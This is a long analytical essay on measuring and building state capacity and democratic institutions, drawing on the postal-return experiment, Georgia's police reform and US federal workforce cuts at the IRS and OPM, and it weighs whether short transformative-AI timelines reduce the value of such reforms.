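# Strengthening state capacity and democratic institutions before transformative AI

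## What state capacity and democratic institutions are

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, including collecting the taxes it levies, enforcing the laws it passes and running the services it promises. Democratic institutions are the arrangements through which people choose and restrain those who govern them, such as elections, legislatures, courts and a free press. Governments, development banks and charities have spent decades trying to strengthen both, mostly assuming that slow work pays off over a long future. People who expect artificial intelligence to remake society within a few years have reason to doubt that assumption. Whether they are right depends partly on what exactly one hopes to build, and the terms are vague enough that they need defining first.

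### Measuring what a state can do

Political scientists broadly agree that state capacity involves implementing goals, but they disagree about most other parts of its definition. *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (Hanson and Sigman, 2021) cites a review that found at least seven dimensions of capacity in use, adds several more, and then narrows the list to three.

Extractive capacity is the ability to raise revenue. Besides passing tax laws, the state has to reach its population, keep records on it, employ collectors it can trust and deter evasion. Coercive capacity is the ability to defend borders, keep order and compel obedience to the law. Administrative capacity covers the trained staff, data, monitoring and coordination that a government needs to develop policy, deliver services and regulate business.

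Hanson and Sigman exclude results such as school enrolment from their definition of state capacity, because a government with poor schools may be unable to run good ones or may have chosen to spend the money elsewhere. They also exclude how rulers reach decisions. Drawing on a distinction made by the sociologist Michael Mann, they count a state's infrastructural power (its ability to get decisions implemented throughout its territory) as capacity, but not its despotic power (the range of things its elite can do without negotiating with anyone else).

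Nobody can observe capacity directly, so they treat it as a latent variable, a hidden quantity that one infers from the things it ought to influence. They use 21 indicators. Some are hard numbers, such as tax revenue as a share of GDP, military spending per head and how often a country holds a census. Others are expert ratings of the bureaucracy or of law and order. A few are indirect: a state that gets much of its tax from incomes probably has good records, whereas one that lives off customs duties may need little more than a guarded port. For each indicator in each country and year, the model is

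x = c + λy + ε

where x is the indicator's value, y the country's hidden capacity that year, λ how strongly the indicator responds to capacity, c a constant and ε an error term. A Bayesian simulation then estimates the capacity scores and the λ values together from all the data. The method copes with gaps, which matters because half of all country-years have 12 indicators or fewer. It yields a score for each country in each year from 1960 to 2015, on a scale from about −2.3 to 3. Our World in Data's *State Capacity Index* (2023) republishes the scores, which cover 177 countries.

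Hanson and Sigman also tried to estimate the three dimensions separately, but the simulation did not settle on stable estimates with two or three hidden variables, so the published index is a single number. They take this as a sign that the dimensions reinforce one another, since taxes pay for police and clerks, who make it possible to collect taxes. That seems plausible, though some of the overlap could come from the raters. Critics of one of the bureaucracy ratings suspect that analysts rate a country higher when its economy is doing well. The index relies heavily on such judgements, and its correlation is 0.81 with rated bureaucratic quality but 0.03 with the number of police officers per head.

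It also correlates at 0.79 with income per head (in logs), so it may mostly measure wealth. Hanson and Sigman's best evidence against this compares countries that had the same income in 1960 and similar levels of democracy and taxation since. Those that scored one point higher on capacity in 1960 had about 12 fewer infant deaths per 1,000 in 2010. Wealth alone would not produce this correlation, though it does not prove that capacity reduced infant deaths.

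### The same rule in 159 countries

A country can have excellent policies on paper and very little capacity to carry them out. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock (2016), in *The Big Stuck in State Capability for Policy Implementation*, argue that many governments have learned to produce policies, programmes and projects without learning to implement them. More than 25 years after committing under the Convention on the Rights of the Child to register every birth, countries such as Bangladesh, India, Nigeria and Uganda were still registering fewer than 40% of children. Some of these governments may never have cared much about registering births, but lack of interest is a less plausible explanation for the results of the postal experiment that Andrews and colleagues also discuss.

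For *Letter Grading Government Efficiency*, Chong, La Porta and colleagues (2014) mailed ten letters to each of 159 countries between December 2010 and February 2011, sending two to each of the country's five largest cities. Each address combined a real city and postcode with an invented business and an invented street named after a Nobel laureate in economics or a famous composer. Each envelope had a return address at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire and a request to send the letter back if undeliverable.

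All 159 countries subscribe to the Universal Postal Union, whose rules require them to return such a letter within a month and make the sending country, here the United States, pay for the return. Every post office therefore had the same policy, and the cost of return postage cannot explain a poor country's failure to return a letter. Corruption cannot explain it either, because no clerk abroad could ask the sender for a bribe.

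About 59% of the letters came back within the year or so that the researchers kept count, and 35% came back within 90 days. Twenty-one countries returned all ten, including Canada, Germany and Japan but also Uruguay, Barbados and Algeria. Sixteen returned none, among them Russia, Egypt, Nigeria and Ghana. High-income countries sent back 85% on average and low-income countries 32%. (Andrews and colleagues tidy the result a little in retelling it. They have Finland, Norway and Uruguay returning every letter within 90 days, where the original data show nine out of ten by then and the last one later. The range from zero to 100 percent holds on either measure.)

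Postal staffing, equipment and technology accounted for only about 30% of the variation between countries. At a given level of resources, countries that recruit civil servants on merit did better, while the relative pay of public employees made no detectable difference. Hanson and Sigman later used the same letters to check their capacity index. At equal income, a country one point higher on the index returned about 21 percentage points more letters. Once capacity was accounted for, income no longer had a statistically significant effect.

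Returning a letter is among the simplest tasks a state performs, so it is not enough to judge a whole government by. Performance also varies widely within a country. India put a spacecraft into orbit around Mars in 2014, but Andrews and colleagues describe the country's record in health, education, tax and regulation as "flailing" at best. They find some hope in this gap, because it means that one organisation can become good at its job even when most others in the country have not.

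### Capacity, democracy and the rule of law

Standard definitions of democracy don't cover whether the state can deliver services such as the mail. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the annual survey of the V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, uses two of these definitions. Electoral democracy requires recurring free and fair elections, winners who hold real power, universal suffrage, parties that can form and compete, and enough freedom of speech, media and civil society to make the contest reasonably level. Liberal democracy also requires working checks on the executive by the legislature and the courts, and a rule of law strong enough to protect equal civil liberties. At the end of 2025, the report counted 87 democracies, only 31 of them liberal, and 92 autocracies. A country can meet the electoral definition without meeting the liberal one. The United States lost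 its status as a liberal democracy in 2025 as checks on the presidency weakened, but its elections remained largely unaffected.

The rule of law means that public rules bind officials and citizens alike and that independent courts enforce them. It is hard to classify as either state capacity or democracy, because the same courts that make a state more capable by reliably enforcing contracts can also restrain it by striking down a president's decree.

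Factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden factors behind the correlations among many measures, gives some idea of how governance divides into distinct parts. In a Harvard undergraduate thesis, *Distinguishing Earth, Water, Fire, and Air*, Drumm (2015) pooled the indicators of four governance indexes (46 by Drumm's count, 45 by Andrews and colleagues') and found four factors. The largest, "effectiveness", includes the World Bank's ratings of government effectiveness, rule of law and control of corruption. The World Bank's rating of voice and accountability belongs to a different factor, which Drumm calls "political gumption" and Andrews and colleagues interpret as something like democracy. The other two factors concern tensions inside a country and pressures from outside it. Singapore scores highest on effectiveness and Somalia lowest, while North Korea scores lowest on political gumption.

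In the World Bank's ratings, the rule of law groups with state capacity, but those ratings stress contracts, property rights, police and crime. An index from the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, defines the rule of law as state powers checking one another and guaranteeing civil rights. When Drumm analysed that index alone, its rule-of-law indicator grouped firmly with political gumption. The two organisations use the same name for different things, so someone who proposes to "strengthen the rule of law" could mean better enforcement or stronger restraints on the state.

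Drumm's undergraduate thesis is limited evidence, because the sample was too small to confirm the pooled result on fresh data and the adviser, Pritchett, was one of the three economists and development scholars who then cited it. The three do say that they had sorted the indicators in much the same way before seeing the analysis. A more serious challenge comes from *Good data on good government* (Dolan 2024), a study for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. It compared eight indexes across 153 countries, some measuring state capacity, some liberal democracy and some a mixture, and found that nearly all the information fitted into one underlying component rather than two. Drumm's own figures point the same way, since the first factor initially extracted accounted for more than five times as much variation as the second.

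Both findings can be true, because state capacity and democracy can be correlated and still be different things. Most countries that govern competently are also fairly free, so the distinction rests on the exceptions, and Dolan finds some large ones. Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar rank 9th, 27th and 28th of the 153 countries on capacity, far above what their scores for liberal democracy would predict. A high capacity score also doesn't show that a government behaves well. Dolan notes that a government could earn one by efficiently suppressing every religion except the one it favours.

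State capacity and democracy occur in all four combinations. Denmark has high levels of both, scoring 9.5 out of 10 on Andrews and colleagues' scale of state capability and ranking in V-Dem's top three for democracy. The United Arab Emirates has capacity without democracy. Of the 102 countries that Andrews and colleagues class as historically developing, it is one of only eight with strong capability, and Nord and colleagues count the Gulf monarchies among the most autocratic states in the world. Ghana is close to the reverse, since it is an electoral democracy but sits at the very bottom of the middle band for capability. Sudan has neither. The comparison is rough because the capability scores date from 2012 and the democracy ratings from 2025, but the differences between these countries are large.

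### Institutional decision-making

A government can have free elections and a competent civil service and still make bad decisions. Institutional decision-making is how organisations gather information, forecast, deliberate and choose. Interest in reforming it is strongest in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. *Improving decision making in key institutions*, a profile by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation close to that movement, describes the aim as helping governments and other important bodies with complex, high-stakes decisions, especially those that bear on global catastrophes. The profile covers forecasting, prediction markets, structured methods for group judgement, corporate governance and voting reform. 80,000 Hours thinks this may be among the most valuable work available, and reports that the people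 it consulted disagree a lot about which part of it to do.

Moss, Clayton and Green, who organised a working group on the subject, break a good decision into six parts: framing the question, settling goals, generating options, gathering evidence, reasoning soundly from it and committing to act. Committing to act includes whether the decision will be fully implemented, which is where their subject overlaps with state capacity. Their definition also includes aligning institutions' decisions with effective altruist values. A finance ministry has no particular reason to accept that criterion, but the part about decision quality doesn't depend on it. By "key institutions" they mean centrally managed bodies that control disproportionate funds or set rules and norms for many people. They leave open whether parliaments qualify, so this category overlaps only partly with democratic institutions.

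Forecasting is the most developed example. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament on world events. The winning team, led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, studied people with unusually good track records. The best of these "superforecasters" drew on many kinds of information instead of extrapolating a single trend, and their pooled predictions tended to beat even the best individual's. An agency can adopt these methods without constitutional change. So far, though, the gains have come mostly on well-defined questions about the near future. 80,000 Hours says that reliable forecasting of vaguer matters more than a few years ahead is unproven, and that little is known about how much large institutions change what they do in response to better forecasts.

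### Transformative AI and the question it raises

Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, whatever the system's design. Some forecasters use a narrower milestone, such as the automation of AI research, which may come at a different time from the wider change. A timeline is an estimate of when transformative AI will arrive, ideally given as probabilities spread over many years rather than a single date. People with short timelines expect it within a few years.

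When transformative AI will arrive affects what is worth doing now. For example, 80,000 Hours says most efforts to reduce the risks do more good before such systems exist, so it makes sense to recruit mid-career professionals if the systems are close, but there is time to train students if they are decades away. Timelines also matter for strengthening institutions, which takes much longer. Andrews and colleagues find that most countries build state capacity very slowly, if at all.

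A reform begun today, such as merit-based hiring in a civil service, firmer protection for judges or a forecasting unit inside a ministry, would have some value if AI stayed roughly as it is. Does the expected arrival of transformative AI raise or lower that value?

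## The case that short AI timelines make institution building pointless

Some people think that transformative AI lowers the value of such reforms almost to zero. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Useful institutional reform takes longer than the time left before transformative AI arrives.
2. A reform yields little before it is complete.
3. After the arrival, either aligned AI (AI that does what people intend) can do the job better, or misaligned AI makes the job irrelevant.
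4. So institutional reform begun now is worth almost nothing.

Premise 2 rules out benefits while a reform is under way, premise 1 rules out benefits between its completion and the arrival of AI, and premise 3 rules out benefits after that. If all three are true, the conclusion follows. But each has to be true almost without exception, because if a reform delivers a third of its benefits before it is complete, later events don't undo them.

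Premise 1 depends on how fast countries have built courts and civil services in the past, and on how likely each arrival date for transformative AI is. The historical record also bears on premise 2, since some reforms bring benefits in stages. Premise 3 depends on whether AI could supply the competence that a government lacks, whether today's institutions affect how AI's arrival goes, and whether democratic checks would hold once the powerful no longer need human workers. The kind of reform also matters. A more capable state may not be a better one, in which case the work could be worthless even without AI. And a small body built to deal with AI may take much less time to set up than a better civil service, in which case premise 1 would not apply to it.

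### Karnofsky's two reasons

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, holds a milder view. A reader of his essays on AI, who had despaired of governments' ability to cope with the technology, asked whether new institutions such as prediction markets, better voting systems and charter cities (new cities with their own rules) might help. The reader admitted these could take decades to mature, but thought them worth backing in case advanced AI came in the second half of the century or later.

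Karnofsky replied that better institutions were a good goal and that some of the work was exciting, but gave two reasons for concentrating on other things. One was that the "timelines don't match up" problem is big. The other was that it is really hard to find specific interventions that would improve all decision-making, because the long-run effects of a reform such as a new voting system are hard to predict as circumstances change. Karnofsky would rather work out which measures most reduce the biggest risks, then look for institutional changes that would help people evaluate and act on those measures.

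This explains one person's priorities, but it is far from showing that institutional work is worth almost nothing. Only the mismatch of timelines depends on AI arriving soon. If transformative AI were 60 years away, there would be plenty of time to change a voting system, but the effects of the change would be at least as hard to foresee, since the world would also change over those 60 years. Anyone persuaded by the unpredictability should be wary of general institutional reform on any timeline.

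Caleb Watney argues in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* that an institution that handles one problem well is more likely to handle others well. A government whose officials are alert enough to respond quickly to new biological and computer security threats is also more likely to streamline clinical trials for AI-designed drugs. Both depend on the same building blocks of capacity, so a reformer doesn't have to know which problem will come up.

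That seems right for skilled staff and good information, which help with nearly any task. The argument is much weaker for Karnofsky's own example, a new voting system, because it changes who wins elections, and better administration will then serve whatever the winners want. A correlation between good outcomes also doesn't show which reform would cause them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) avoids some of this difficulty by listing specific government investments that should hold their value whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, including technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems and forums for international coordination. Most of these are designed for AI, which is closer to Karnofsky's approach than to general reform.

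### Three ways AI could make court reform useless

Hayley Clatterbuck and colleagues at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good, examined the wider claim that short timelines make work on anything except AI useless or nearly useless. They had often heard it from people in effective altruism, including potential funders. They divided it into three versions: AI might solve the problem being worked on, it might kill the people who have that problem, or it might change the world so much that today's plans no longer apply.

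Suppose a country sets out to make its courts faster and more independent over 15 years by modernising how they handle cases and having an independent commission, instead of the president, choose judges.

In the optimistic version of this argument, AI becomes far more capable than people and fixes the courts itself. Someone asked the general question in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *AI can solve all EA problems, so why keep focusing on them?*, and a commenter answered that much of the movement already agreed. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) critically describes a political form of the idea, in which optimists expect human-level AI to reopen every question of governance because it would give humanity huge amounts of almost instant intellectual work.

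A commenter offered a more careful defence in reply to Stephen Casper, an AI researcher who wants the AI safety community to make building governmental capacity one of its core priorities. The commenter argued that people could solve most coordination problems by being smarter, so systems vastly more competent than humans would make most present institutional difficulties obsolete. The commenter cared about whether future institutions govern well and attached no value to existing institutions as such.

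This argument is fairly convincing for slow courts. AI could summarise files, find precedents and draft routine judgments, and might clear in two years a backlog that would have taken reformers 15. The argument is much less convincing for judicial independence, because a president who appoints compliant judges wants them to be compliant, and better ideas from AI would not change that.

A framework from Clatterbuck and colleagues explains the difference. A project may need several kinds of progress: new knowledge, cultural change, political and legal change, and money. The more of these it needs, and the less they depend on one another, the less likely AI is to complete the project alone. Clatterbuck and colleagues are most confident that AI will help with knowledge, expect it to help with money too, and are much less sure about culture and politics. They also ask whether opponents will use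 the same tools. No lobby would use AI to make malaria more resistant to drugs, but a president who wants pliant judges can use it to defend the old system. Even an aligned AI might be unable to bring about reform, because if it obeys the law, it must obey the laws that block reform.

They also argued that physical and economic bottlenecks would slow AI down. For example, they thought factory farming would persist for years while companies built plants to grow meat from cells. A commenter replied that AI could design better processes, investors would have far more money, and companies could build many plants at once. Clatterbuck conceded that this part of the argument was "a really weak plank" and relied mainly on social and legal barriers instead. Court reform faces largely those barriers, so the concession does little to weaken the case for it.

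In the pessimistic version of this argument, misaligned AI kills everyone or takes control, and it no longer matters who appoints the judges. Clatterbuck and colleagues respond by citing the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at about one in ten over the next century, against one in a thousand for nuclear weapons. At that risk, work on other problems keeps its value in the nine cases out of ten where the catastrophe doesn't happen. Someone who thinks catastrophe is 90% likely would have to write off most of the value of court reform, but so far the disagreement is about how likely catastrophe is. There are also disasters that people survive, such as entrenched totalitarianism, and work that helps to avoid those, which might include building independent courts, becomes more important.

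In the remaining version, AI makes the reformers' plans obsolete without saving or destroying the courts themselves. Reformers might spend a decade designing procedures for human lawyers, only for automated ones to file a thousand times as many cases. It would then be wiser to save money and start again once AI's effects are clearer. Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that there is always some reason to wait until one knows more. But a field that pauses loses its experts and may have nobody left to guide it when work resumes. Much current work on AI could also become obsolete in the same way.

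Their other reply is weaker. They suggest that if AI is as likely to help a cause as to hinder it, the two possibilities may cancel out, leaving the present plan as the best choice. But obsolescence only reduces the value of court procedures, so the effects would cancel out only if AI were equally likely to make the same procedures more useful than expected, and nobody has shown that. A better response is to redesign the work. Deena Mousa, a programme officer in global health philanthropy, notes that her field has historically assumed the future will be relatively similar to the past, and she has invited proposals for projects suited to a world that AI has transformed. Court reformers could likewise start with the rules that automated lawyers would not disrupt, such as those on who appoints judges and who can dismiss them.

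### One event or many

In all three versions, the whole value of the future has to pass through a bottleneck, the arrival of AI. Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that the bottleneck is so narrow. They think that even on short timelines, the transition may consist of many separate changes spread over years and places. Courts might still be hearing cases in much the usual way long after AI had transformed software or drug discovery. In that case, the reform would not have to be finished before transformative AI "arrives".

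They support this with a forecast Bertrand Russell made in 1951. He wrote that, barring something unforeseeable, the century would end with human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government. None of these happened, and ordinary diplomacy and international agreements continued to matter. Casper also notes that nuclear weapons could have given one country control of the world in the 1940s but did not.

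One technology is limited evidence, and AI might do the work of the diplomats and officials who manage it, which nuclear weapons could not. Still, the commenter who disagreed with Casper described the decisive period as lasting "at most a few decades", which is enough time for a good deal of court reform. Premise 1 requires the period to last only a few years and end abruptly.

### Undercut or outweighed

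Clatterbuck and colleagues consider only whether AI undercuts a project by removing its benefit. They deliberately leave out whether other work outweighs the project, which happens when the benefit remains but the same effort would do more good elsewhere. A commenter objected that this misses the main argument for putting AI first, which is that AI matters so much that work on it nearly always does more good, even if other projects keep their value.

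Clatterbuck conceded that the question of undercutting would not matter if other projects were always outweighed and never undercut, but doubted that this holds in general. Some large projects might have huge effects in areas where AI makes little difference. AI can also make a project more valuable. Restricting the ingredients of biological weapons does only moderate good now, because would-be attackers mainly lack knowledge. If AI supplies that knowledge, the restrictions become far more valuable. The commenter accepted that such cases could exist but thought them rare. Another commenter worried that people would ask whether their current work was useless, when they should ask whether they could do much more good with something else.

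The same dispute arose in August 2026. Conrad (2026), in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, gave at least even odds that transformative AI would arrive within about six years, and urged funders in other fields to adapt their strategies. A commenter found it odd to revise one's timelines so much without reconsidering whether to stay in the field. Conrad, who funds alternatives to meat, agreed that people should consider switching, but said the advice was for those who had decided against it. Conrad expected most grantmakers to stay, partly because they know their fields best, but also wondered whether adapting in this way was still a form of denial.

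I think the objection succeeds against the analysis, which never claimed to rule out outweighing.

The argument is strongest for donors who can fund any cause. They have to compare, say, court reform with AI safety, and showing that court reform would still help if timelines are short doesn't settle which is better. But governments and development banks pay for much of the world's institution building, and a justice ministry cannot spend its budget on AI research instead. Someone who has run courts for 20 years may not be much use in an AI laboratory either. For these funders and workers, it matters a great deal whether institution building would still help.

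### Losing part of the value

Transformative AI could reduce the value of other work without making it worthless. One commenter suggested to Clatterbuck and colleagues that it might cut the expected value of such work by 50–90%, which would still justify moving substantial resources. Clatterbuck agreed that the prospect of AI solving a problem can take "chunks" out of a project's value, but opposed applying one percentage to everything, since AI could make some problems worse and the work on them more valuable.

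When Rethink Priorities (2026) launched a fund that divides donations among global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks, its staff chose a 40% discount for the effects of AI. They based it on informal conversations with several people who work on AI or on comparing causes. They call the figure an approximation and hope to replace it with something more rigorous. They found that raising it to 90% would send little more money to AI. Global catastrophic risks as a whole would get less, probably because the discount also applies to work on pandemics and nuclear weapons.

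A flat percentage ignores timing, which an annual discount rate takes into account. If the rate is r, a benefit B that arrives in t years is worth

B / (1 + r)^t

today. OscarD (2022), in *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, pointed out that GiveWell's 4% rate included only 1.4 percentage points for the chance that some major event would radically change the world. That looked too low to anyone who expected transformative AI soon. Raising the rate to 7% would reduce the estimated cost-effectiveness of deworming charities by about 45%, because much of the benefit of treating children comes years later, when they are adults and earn more.

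The same change in the discount rate, from 4% to 7%, would affect the two halves of the court reform differently. If quicker case handling starts to help people in five years, that benefit would lose about 13% of its present value, while the benefit of judges' independence would lose about 43% if it came only after 20 years. Someone who shares Conrad's even odds of transformative AI within six years would need a rate much higher than 7%, which would widen the gap between the quick benefit and the slow one.

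## How long institutions take to build and to break

The five- and 20-year delays in the court example were only illustrations. The strength of the premise that useful reform takes longer than the time left before transformative AI depends on how long real reforms take. The premise is well supported for turning a weak state into a strong one and much less supported for fixing a single agency. It does not apply to preserving an institution that already works.

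### Centuries at the present pace

Andrews and colleagues estimated how fast states improve, using an average of three measures of state capability. The first is the average of the International Country Risk Guide's ratings of corruption, law and order, and bureaucratic quality. The second is the Failed State Index's public services score. The third is the average of the World Bank's ratings of government effectiveness, control of corruption and the rule of law. Before combining the measures, they rescaled each one so that the lowest score on record, usually Somalia's, became 0 and the highest, usually Singapore's, became 10.

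A typical developed country scores about 8. Andrews and colleagues set the threshold for "strong" capability at 6.5, just above Uruguay's score. Of their 102 historically developing countries, eight exceeded that threshold in 2012, 45 were in the middle band between 4 and 6.5, and 49 were weak or very weak.

They also calculated each country's trend from 1996 to 2012 or 2013. Of the 49 weak or very weak states, 36 were getting worse. For a country that is improving, the time it needs to reach strong capability at its recent pace is

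years = (6.5 − current score) / annual gain

Bangladesh scored 3.26 and was gaining 0.013 points a year. At that rate, it would need (6.5 − 3.26) / 0.013, or about 249 years, to reach 6.5. Andrews and colleagues give 244, presumably because they used the unrounded annual gain. Only three of the 13 improving countries would reach 6.5 within 90 years: Liberia, Guinea-Bissau and Niger. All three were rebounding from a very low point, and two of them had been declining again since 2006.

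These figures are not forecasts. Uganda's is 6,001 years mostly because the calculation divides by a number close to zero. The trends are also less certain than the levels. All three measures correlate above 0.83 on which states are capable, but the two that go back to 1996 correlate at only 0.55 on which states are improving. The World Bank also recentres its ratings every year, so a country that improves at the same rate as everyone else appears not to improve.

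Guatemala's long-run rate of progress can be estimated without data on recent trends. It has been independent since 1839 and scored 3.43 in 2012. If it started at 2.5, roughly the level below which a state is at risk of falling apart, it has gained at most 0.0054 points a year on average. At that rate, it would reach strong capability in 2584. Even at 0.032 points a year, the rate of countries at the 90th percentile of recent progress, it would need until 2108. An average over 173 years can include periods of fast progress that later declines cancelled out, so it does not prove that fast progress is impossible. South Korea and Chile did reach strong capability, but they are the only large countries among the eight that have.

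### Why repeated reforms change so little

Andrews and colleagues describe many governments as caught in a "capability trap," in which the state keeps reforming but does not get better at carrying out policy. They compare these governments to a truck stuck in a rut, where more power only spins the wheels.

"Isomorphic mimicry" means copying the outward form of institutions that work in other countries. Governments across the developing world have adopted similar "best practice" budget rules, but many still cannot carry out their spending plans. Others put more teachers through training college but cannot get them to turn up and teach. A donor can easily confirm that a budget law or a training college exists. If that is enough to keep the funding, nobody involved has much reason to ask whether children are learning.

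The other cause is "premature load bearing", or giving a new body demanding tasks before it can cope with them. A young tax office might manage a simple sales tax on a few hundred large firms. If it must also run an income tax full of exemptions in its first year, inspectors will face more evasion and more offers of bribes than they are trained to handle or their managers can control. The staff may then develop bad habits that outlast the overload.

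Both problems probably get worse when reformers are in a hurry. Someone who expects transformative AI in five years will be tempted to copy a respected foreign agency and give it hard problems immediately. Andrews and colleagues regard three-year and five-year plans to build state capability as wishful thinking that can do damage. Short timelines may therefore make this kind of reform less valuable, because they leave less time for it and encourage methods that tend to fail.

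### Where the projections do not reach

The 102 countries do not include the United States, Britain and the rest of the long-developed world. Those states do not have to rise from 3 to 6.5, so the estimated time for that rise has little bearing on what they could improve in five years.

China, one of the 102, was in the middle band in 2012 and was losing 0.015 points a year while its economy grew very fast. Its mediocre average evidently did not stop it from becoming one of the two leading AI powers, which complicates the idea that the states leading in AI are all highly capable. The data are more than a decade old, so they don't show how well China governs now.

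A state-wide average is a poor guide to any one part of the state, as India's Mars mission showed, so the 249-year figure for Bangladesh is not an estimate of how long it would take to fix the country's tax office.

### Reforms that took a few years

Georgia's police are the best-known example. Before the Rose Revolution at the end of 2003, Georgian traffic officers lived largely on bribes. The new government considered bringing in honest recruits gradually but expected the older officers to corrupt them. *Fighting Corruption in Public Services*, a World Bank book, recounts that the reformers decided to fire all 16,000 traffic police at once. Some reformers worried about road safety until a new force was ready, but they concluded that the officers' absence would make little difference, since they had stopped drivers only to collect money.

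The government then hired and trained a new patrol police. By January 2012, when the World Bank published its account, only Finland's police ranked ahead of Georgia's for freedom from corruption in a survey of 86 countries. The reformers also went after corruption in other services, including tax, customs, electricity and university entrance exams.

*Fighting Corruption in Public Services* attributes the speed to a few decisions. Georgia's government showed early on that influential people would no longer get special treatment. It quickly passed laws against organised crime and laws that let it confiscate illegally obtained property. It also attacked corruption on many fronts at once, while reformers elsewhere have often settled for piecemeal efforts because they lacked capacity. Acting on many fronts goes against the advice not to overload new institutions, but it seems to have worked in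 Georgia.

This story calls for caution because the World Bank chose a success to study and relied partly on interviews with the officials responsible for it. The reforms also came just after a revolution had removed the previous government, and a charity or development bank cannot create that condition. At the book's launch, the World Bank (2012) listed whether the gains would last among the questions it set out to answer. In 2025, Georgia had the second-largest fall of any country on V-Dem's index of electoral democracy, according to the V-Dem Steering Committee's *Release statement for version 16 of the V-Dem dataset*. The quick success in administration therefore gave no lasting protection to elections and the press, though this does not mean the traffic police are taking bribes again.

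Democratic institutions can also recover quickly. The government of Mauritius censored the media, harassed journalists and was caught wiretapping, and by 2023 Nord and colleagues no longer counted the country as a democracy. Voters replaced the government in 2024, and Mauritius was an electoral democracy again in 2025. Guatemala, which at its historical pace would need until 2584 to build a strong state, took about two years to repair its democracy. Its democracy score fell between 2018 and 2022. Opposition candidate Bernardo Arévalo won the 2023 election and took office despite many attempts to overturn the result, and by 2025 the score was slightly above its 2017 level.

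These countries were restoring a democracy they had recently had, and enough of it had survived for an opposition to win an election and take power. That is easier than building a democracy for the first time. Even so, recoveries can be incomplete or brief. Poland changed its government in 2023 but remains below its 2015 level of democracy, because the new government has struggled to undo some of what the old one left behind. Zambia regained its status as a democracy in 2022 and lost it again in 2025.

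### How fast the US government shrank

A capable state can lose staff quickly, as the United States recently has. *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), a report from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), covers 22 of the 24 largest federal agencies. Their combined civilian workforce fell 11.3% between December 2024 and January 2026, from about 2.27 million to 2.01 million. About 378,000 people left and 127,000 joined. The Department of Homeland Security shrank by about 1% and the Department of Education by nearly 46%. The foreign aid agency USAID did not answer GAO's request, but government personnel data show that it went from 4,895 employees to 258. USAID had paid for much institution building in other countries, so its collapse also interrupted that work.

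The US government lost staff in 2025 far faster than it had added them. Pew Research Center's *Federal workforce shrank 10% in Trump’s first year back in office* (2026) puts that year's net loss at nearly 238,000 workers across the whole federal government. The workforce had grown by about 78,000 between December 2016 and December 2020. On Pew's figures, the 2025 loss left it smaller than it had been nine years earlier.

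There is little sign of a rebound in the US federal workforce. *Workforce Changes*, a running count by the Office of Personnel Management, showed a net loss of 258,108 employees between 20 January 2025 and September 2026, though some defence data for the last month were incomplete.

Headcount is a crude measure, since a government can employ people it does not need. The administration presented the cuts as a way to make agencies more efficient, but it did not always check which skills it was losing. The General Services Administration (GSA) manages about 8,500 federal properties. It pushed out around half of its public buildings workforce without first analysing what skills the work required, according to a GAO investigation reported in Government Executive's *Severe staffing cuts at GSA are harming agencies across government, watchdog says* (2026). Other agencies then did not know whom to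 contact at the GSA and had to delay projects.

Georgia also dismissed thousands of traffic police at once, but its reformers had a specific reason to think the officers contributed nothing, and they trained a replacement force.

An agency can replace its staff faster than it can replace their experience. The Office of Personnel Management lost 35% of its staff between December 2024 and March 2026, and GAO's *Recent Federal Workforce Changes at OPM* (2026) found that 57% of those who left had served for 11 years or more. The agency could hire the same number of people next year, but if transformative AI arrives soon, none of them will have served for 11 years by then.

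### What the cuts did to the tax agency

The effects are easiest to trace at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes. Its workforce fell 27%, from about 102,000 before the 2025 filing season to 74,000 at the start of the 2026 season. In one year it had two commissioners, five acting commissioners and a chief executive officer. A law enacted in July 2025 also made more than 100 changes to the tax code, many backdated to January, and the IRS had about half a year to build them into its systems.

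Most taxpayers hardly noticed. The National Taxpayer Advocate's *Objectives Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), from an independent office inside the IRS, concluded that the agency did better than expected in most respects. The IRS successfully programmed its systems for the new law and processed about 139 million individual returns, slightly more than the year before. About 98% of these arrived electronically, and computers handled most of them without human help. The managers who ran the filing season had also stayed in their jobs.

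Most filers had a smooth experience even after the IRS lost a quarter of its staff, which is evidence that such a loss doesn't necessarily cripple an agency. Ellis Chen, a research analyst at the Brookings Institution, credits the smooth filing largely to improvements in digital filing that the IRS has been making since 1986. An agency without four decades of such work might have done much worse.

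Taxpayers who needed to speak to IRS staff got worse service. Chen (2026), in *The Trump administration's IRS cuts undermined filing season performance*, reports that the share of calls answered by staff fell from 70% to 56%, and the average wait rose from eight minutes to 14. On the line for people whose returns the IRS had frozen on suspicion of identity theft, staff answered only 19% of 2.4 million calls. Phone service declined partly because the IRS deliberately moved staff from phones to paperwork, as the National Taxpayer Advocate had recommended. In an earlier year, when the agency had aimed to answer calls quickly, phone staff had spent up to 34% of their time waiting for a call. But the benefit to paperwork did not make up for the worse phone service, since the IRS had 17% more returns and letters needing manual work than in the 2025 season.

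Reversing the cuts was slow. The IRS began hiring again in August 2025, seven months after the cuts started, with permission to hire about 5,400 people. By 1 January 2026 it had hired 66% of the staff it wanted for handling taxpayers' accounts and letters, but only 3% of those it wanted for processing returns. It eventually reassigned around 1,200 computer and personnel specialists, hundreds of whom failed their first certification exam for the new work.

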